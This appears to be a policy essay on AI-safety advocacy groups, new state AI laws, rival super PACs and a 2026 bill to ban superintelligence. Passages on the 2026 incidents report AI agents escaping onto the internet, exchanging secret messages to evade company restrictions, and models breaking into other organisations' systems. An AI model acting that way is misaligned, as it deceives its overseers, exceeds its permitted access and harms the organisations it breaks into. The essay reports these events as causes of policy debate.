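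A movement that warns of extinction might also attract violent people. On April 10, 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Elmore said Moreno-Gama had no role in PauseAI US, which uses separate channels.

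Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction, from Yudkowsky as well as the groups, can radicalize young, anxious people even when nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to confuse groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology, or to blame violence on the mere existence of the former. He thought ignoring their concerns could do more to fuel extremism, as he believes it did with the Luddites.

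Weiss-Blatt's argument is psychologically plausible, since a person who expects everyone to die soon may think almost anything is justified. But the evidence that PauseAI influenced the suspect is weak. He could have encountered the same warning in many places, and Altman himself signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

The groups reply that they forbid violence and give frightened people something else to do. The suspect's time on Stop AI's forum gives this reply little support. He asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting several months before the attack. The rule kept the forum peaceful but evidently did not draw him into peaceful campaigning.

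Stop AI had already had trouble with Kirchner, one of its founders. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after callers warned police that he was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence and allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during the dispute. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

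Two cases in six months are worrying for a small movement, but they can't show whether the groups make violence more or less likely overall, because nobody knows what these men would have done without the groups. PauseAI treats violence as the one failure it might not recover from and has promised to denounce any group that advocates it.

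## How far do the earlier cases apply to the AI groups?

The earlier cases apply only in part. The Environmental Defense Fund had a federal pesticide law to enforce, but the AI groups have no such statute, and the ban they want would not protect anyone if only one country adopted it. However, many people who build AI publicly agree that it is dangerous, unlike the companies that the DDT campaign and Nader fought. Congress now has a bill to ban superintelligence, and security failures at AI companies seem to have contributed more to it than the groups or the book.

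### A book that came from an organization

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025, when PauseAI and ControlAI were already two years old. Yudkowsky helped found their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. For most of its life it did technical research on making advanced AI safe. In early 2024 it announced that this research was unlikely to succeed in time and that it would focus on persuading governments and the public to stop the development of advanced AI. The book was part of that campaign, much as Nader's staff wrote books after he founded his center.

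In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They ask ordinary readers to contact their representatives, vote and protest lawfully. Two months after publication, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, also released a draft agreement for governments to consider.

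The book's website invites readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. This deals with one part of the free-rider problem, because nobody who signs risks turning up alone, but readers can still leave the signing to others.

The book reached the New York Times bestseller list in its first week, but the list ranks books without giving sales. *Success in books*, a statistical study of bestsellers, found that most hardcovers on the list sold between 10,000 and 100,000 copies in their first year. At its peak, Zero Population Growth had one member for every 54 copies of *The Population Bomb*. At that rate, sales in the usual range would produce between 185 and 1,850 new members, spread across several groups and countries. This is only a guess, since an online group is easier to join than one that recruits by post.

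There seems to be no published count of the members or letters the book brought in. PauseAI's London march five months after publication was still small, and the British branch's surge in sign-ups came a year after the book, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Any large effect of the book on membership should have been visible before then.

The book could have influenced politicians and journalists without adding members. A month after it came out, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a halt to the pursuit of superintelligence. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the institute's polling found the public generally agreed. But the institute had been campaigning on the subject since its 2023 letter, so it would probably have issued the statement even without the book.

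### Who can sue under the new AI laws?

The legislatures of California and New York passed the main American laws on the safety of the most advanced AI before the book came out. New York's passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California's passed SB 53 on September 13, three days before publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29.

Advocacy organizations had more to do with the California law. Newsom had vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and Wiener then introduced a milder one. Its official sponsors, the groups that back a bill and campaign for it, included Encode, which began as a youth organization concerned with AI. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI played a leading role. Encode's success suggests that an organization can help get an AI law passed if it asks for much less than a ban.

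SB 53 mainly requires openness. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

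| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue a company for breaking its safety duties | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can an advocacy organization sue? | No | No |

SB 53 also lets employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a serious danger. An advocacy organization could help such an employee, but it could not sue on its own behalf.

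These limits rule out the method that worked against DDT, when judges agreed to review the Secretary of Agriculture's failure to act. The Supreme Court later made such cases harder to bring in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which held that courts should normally presume they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law, unless the statute gives them standards to apply. State courts are also generally reluctant to tell an attorney general whom to prosecute.

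Groups can still complain. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. This resembles the Center for Auto Safety's petition over the Ford Pinto, in which the group's staff gathered evidence and an official decided what to do with it.

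Complaints like this also depend on what the companies choose to promise. SB 53 makes a company follow its published framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

Lawsuits over AI have gone further where someone was already hurt. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, with help from the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy organization. The company later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. Garcia did not need a new AI law, because ordinary liability law covers dangerous products. Nobody can bring that kind of suit over human extinction, because it has not happened and nobody would survive it to sue.

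The AI break-ins of 2026 had victims who could probably show the concrete injury that standing requires. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that OpenAI's models compromised the AI company Hugging Face and reached four other services, that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organizations, and that a Meta model hacked another company. But these victims would mostly want compensation, and Hugging Face is itself an AI business with no obvious wish to stop AI research. If insurers regularly had to pay for AI break-ins, they might have a motive to sue, as they did over the airbag rule.

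Groups can also use older laws against the industry. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets citizens sue polluters. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the NAACP, gave notice that it intended to sue Elon Musk's company xAI under that act over gas turbines powering its data centre in Memphis. A win could make a data centre cleaner or delay it, but a judge in such a case has no power over what the company trains there.

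Companies can also use litigation against the groups. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode, the Midas Project and other critics. Sending a subpoena costs a large company little, but answering one may take a group with a handful of staff weeks of work.

### Two political networks

Business took about ten years to organize against Nader, but the AI industry organized before Congress had passed any law restricting it. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It says it wants one national framework for AI. The news site NOTUS calls this an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. That idea failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it.

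Its main opponent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group with three affiliated super PACs. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political spending, describes this network as a response to Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of its leaders. By April 2026 it had more than $50 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

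| | Leading the Future and its allies | Public First Action and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lighter regulation, set nationally | Safety and transparency rules |
| Known donors | Investors in OpenAI and one of its executives, among others | Anthropic, which gave $20 million, is the only one disclosed |
| Spent by late June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Candidates in primaries | Backed 28, of whom 25 had won and one had lost | Backed candidates in 11 races and lost one |

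The spending totals come from Fortune (2026), which took them from the newsletter Transformer and counted allied groups on each side. The primary results come from an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

The two sides spent similar amounts, which is unusual. In 1978 the consumer movement had far less money than the business lobbies, and in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and his colleagues, corporations spent several times as much as citizen groups.

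The two networks fought directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June. A legislator considering a similar bill would notice his loss, although one defeat in a crowded primary can have many causes. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

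Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge's analysis of election records, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes, found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and its latest filing showed that it still had $34 million.

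The super PACs' spending did poorly in competitive races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed lost, and that Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that cryptocurrency and AI committees, counted together, won all the safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losers.

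The money may still have bought access, since a committee that backs a safe candidate can expect the winner to take its calls, and most members of Congress hold safe seats. But the winner may not support the committee's policies. In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), a letter from 14 organizations, asked five Democrats, including Sam Liccardo of California, to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. By early September Liccardo was writing that Congress should require AI companies to accept pre-release testing and outside audits.

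The money from safety-minded donors also does little for the groups that want a ban. Public First Action campaigns for safety and transparency, and its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, is building some of the most advanced AI and would have to stop much of its work if the ban bill passed. No pesticide maker paid for the Environmental Defense Fund, so the older cases are a poor guide to what happens when part of an industry funds its own regulation. Such funding makes modest laws like SB 53 easier to pass. It may also give politicians a respectable way to say they have dealt with AI risk without supporting a ban, as Nixon's population commission let them put off a national population goal.

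### What the ban bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

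The bill has two main parts. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and it would temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, define superintelligence in two ways:

- AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.
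- AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The first definition is very broad. Some models on sale in 2026 can already match people at a wide range of tasks. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. A court could plausibly read the ban as covering a product that millions of people use. The second definition is closer to the one in the British bill that ControlAI drafted.

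The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

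Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would require companies to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. It would also ban AI with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify its own functions. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty" of being dissolved.

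If the bill passed, a president who disliked the pause could end it early by quickly staffing the department with friends of the industry and issuing weak rules, which advocacy organizations would need to challenge. If Congress or the department allowed outsiders to take part in charter decisions, these groups might also be able to contest charters, as the Union of Concerned Scientists contested reactor licences.

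### What moved Sanders and Casar?

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Sanders's earlier bill, to stop the building of AI data centres |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, and staff of several AI companies publish a letter about slowing down |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce the ban bill |
| September 7 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
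| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil the ban bill |

Of the possible causes of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence, the security incidents have the strongest evidence. The September 3 statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave them as the main reason for the bill. It described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice this activity.

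Two writers helped turn the incident into a political issue. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for the evaluation organization METR, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely shared account of the agents' "secret AI civilizations". Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that these posts got Sanders's attention, and that he called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban. Within a few days, posts by people with technical knowledge had explained to outsiders why specialists were alarmed, which is roughly what a risk book does.

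But the incidents do not fully explain the ban bill, because Sanders already wanted to slow AI down. His March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would have stopped the building of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Its text cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement on superintelligence, along with warnings from company heads and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This is the best evidence that an advocacy organization influenced the ban bill, though indirectly. The institute put the idea of prohibiting superintelligence into words that a senator's staff could quote, and the break-ins then gave Sanders a reason to build a new bill around it.

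Company staff also contributed, some of them before the announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 employees eventually signed it. They asked for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately, which is much less than a ban. Sanders went further. He quoted earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous, and said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

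Coxon's resignation came four days after the announcement, so it cannot have prompted the bill, but it probably helped the bill get noticed. Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him publicly, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. By the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the text, several AI company employees had endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

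The case that ControlAI, PauseAI and the book influenced the bill is much weaker. ControlAI's briefings in Congress may have made some people readier to take the incidents seriously, but nothing in Sanders's public explanations points to any of the three. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, which the book had proposed a year earlier, but Sanders could have taken that idea from the Future of Life Institute, from company heads, or from the history of nuclear arms control, which he mentions.

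Political ambition also played a part. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, notes that possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed to publish AI plans in the preceding weeks. One was Newsom, who ordered faster implementation of a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Nixon and Senate Democrats similarly competed over family planning before Title X, but Sanders's proposed ban lacks comparable bipartisan support.

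### Who stayed out?

When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, it had no other named sponsors and had not yet received a number. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Some groups that worry about superintelligence also held back. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. His caution may have been practical, since a group that wants Republican votes gains little by endorsing a bill from two of the best-known progressives in Congress.

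The Senate already had a milder bill, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced in September 2025. It would have the government assess the most advanced AI, including systems that might become superintelligent. It had one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's referral to a committee.

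The food and drug campaign of the 1930s split in a similar way when Consumers' Research attacked a weakened bill that the women's organizations kept supporting. But that bill had a committed Senate sponsor and the support of a federal agency, and no AI safety bill in Congress has both.

Congress also reacted more slowly to the AI incidents than it did to General Motors' spying on Nader. In 2026, 20 representatives asked for open hearings on AI, and one congressional aide told Irwin that such requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until September 14, and the House was about to leave for the election campaign. Ribicoff's subcommittee was already holding hearings when the GM scandal broke, which suggests that it might help groups to get a committee interested before the next incident.

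### Why a national ban is not enough

The United States could end most of its own use of DDT and get most of the benefit, because the eagles and ospreys lived there. Car safety rules protected American drivers whatever other countries did. A superintelligence built abroad would threaten Americans as much as one built at home, so a domestic ban would reduce the danger only to the extent that it slowed the leading companies or persuaded other governments to join.

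Opponents have used the fear of losing to foreign rivals, a stronger argument than the pesticide industry or the car makers had. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders replied by pointing to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty is a fair precedent for a deal between rivals, but both governments already had the missiles and could count each other's. Computing centres are also large enough to find, although the software they produce is easy to copy and hide.

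An agreement would also need steps that the earlier groups could mostly ignore. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote, and no court will order a president to start talks. The closest earlier case is the campaign against anti-ballistic missiles, which the Union of Concerned Scientists joined. It ended in the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union, which Nixon wanted. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that an administration's support mattered more than money, and in 2026 the administration opposed what the AI groups wanted.

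Other differences help the AI groups. Downs expected the public to lose interest once it saw how much a solution would cost, but new models and incidents keep AI in the news. The industry is divided, and its employees are unusually willing to speak out. Consumer groups in 1978 had favourable polls but few voters who cared much, while the 2026 exit poll suggests that many voters now care about AI and data centres. It is not yet clear how many would still care if Congress first dealt with electricity bills, jobs and local building sites.
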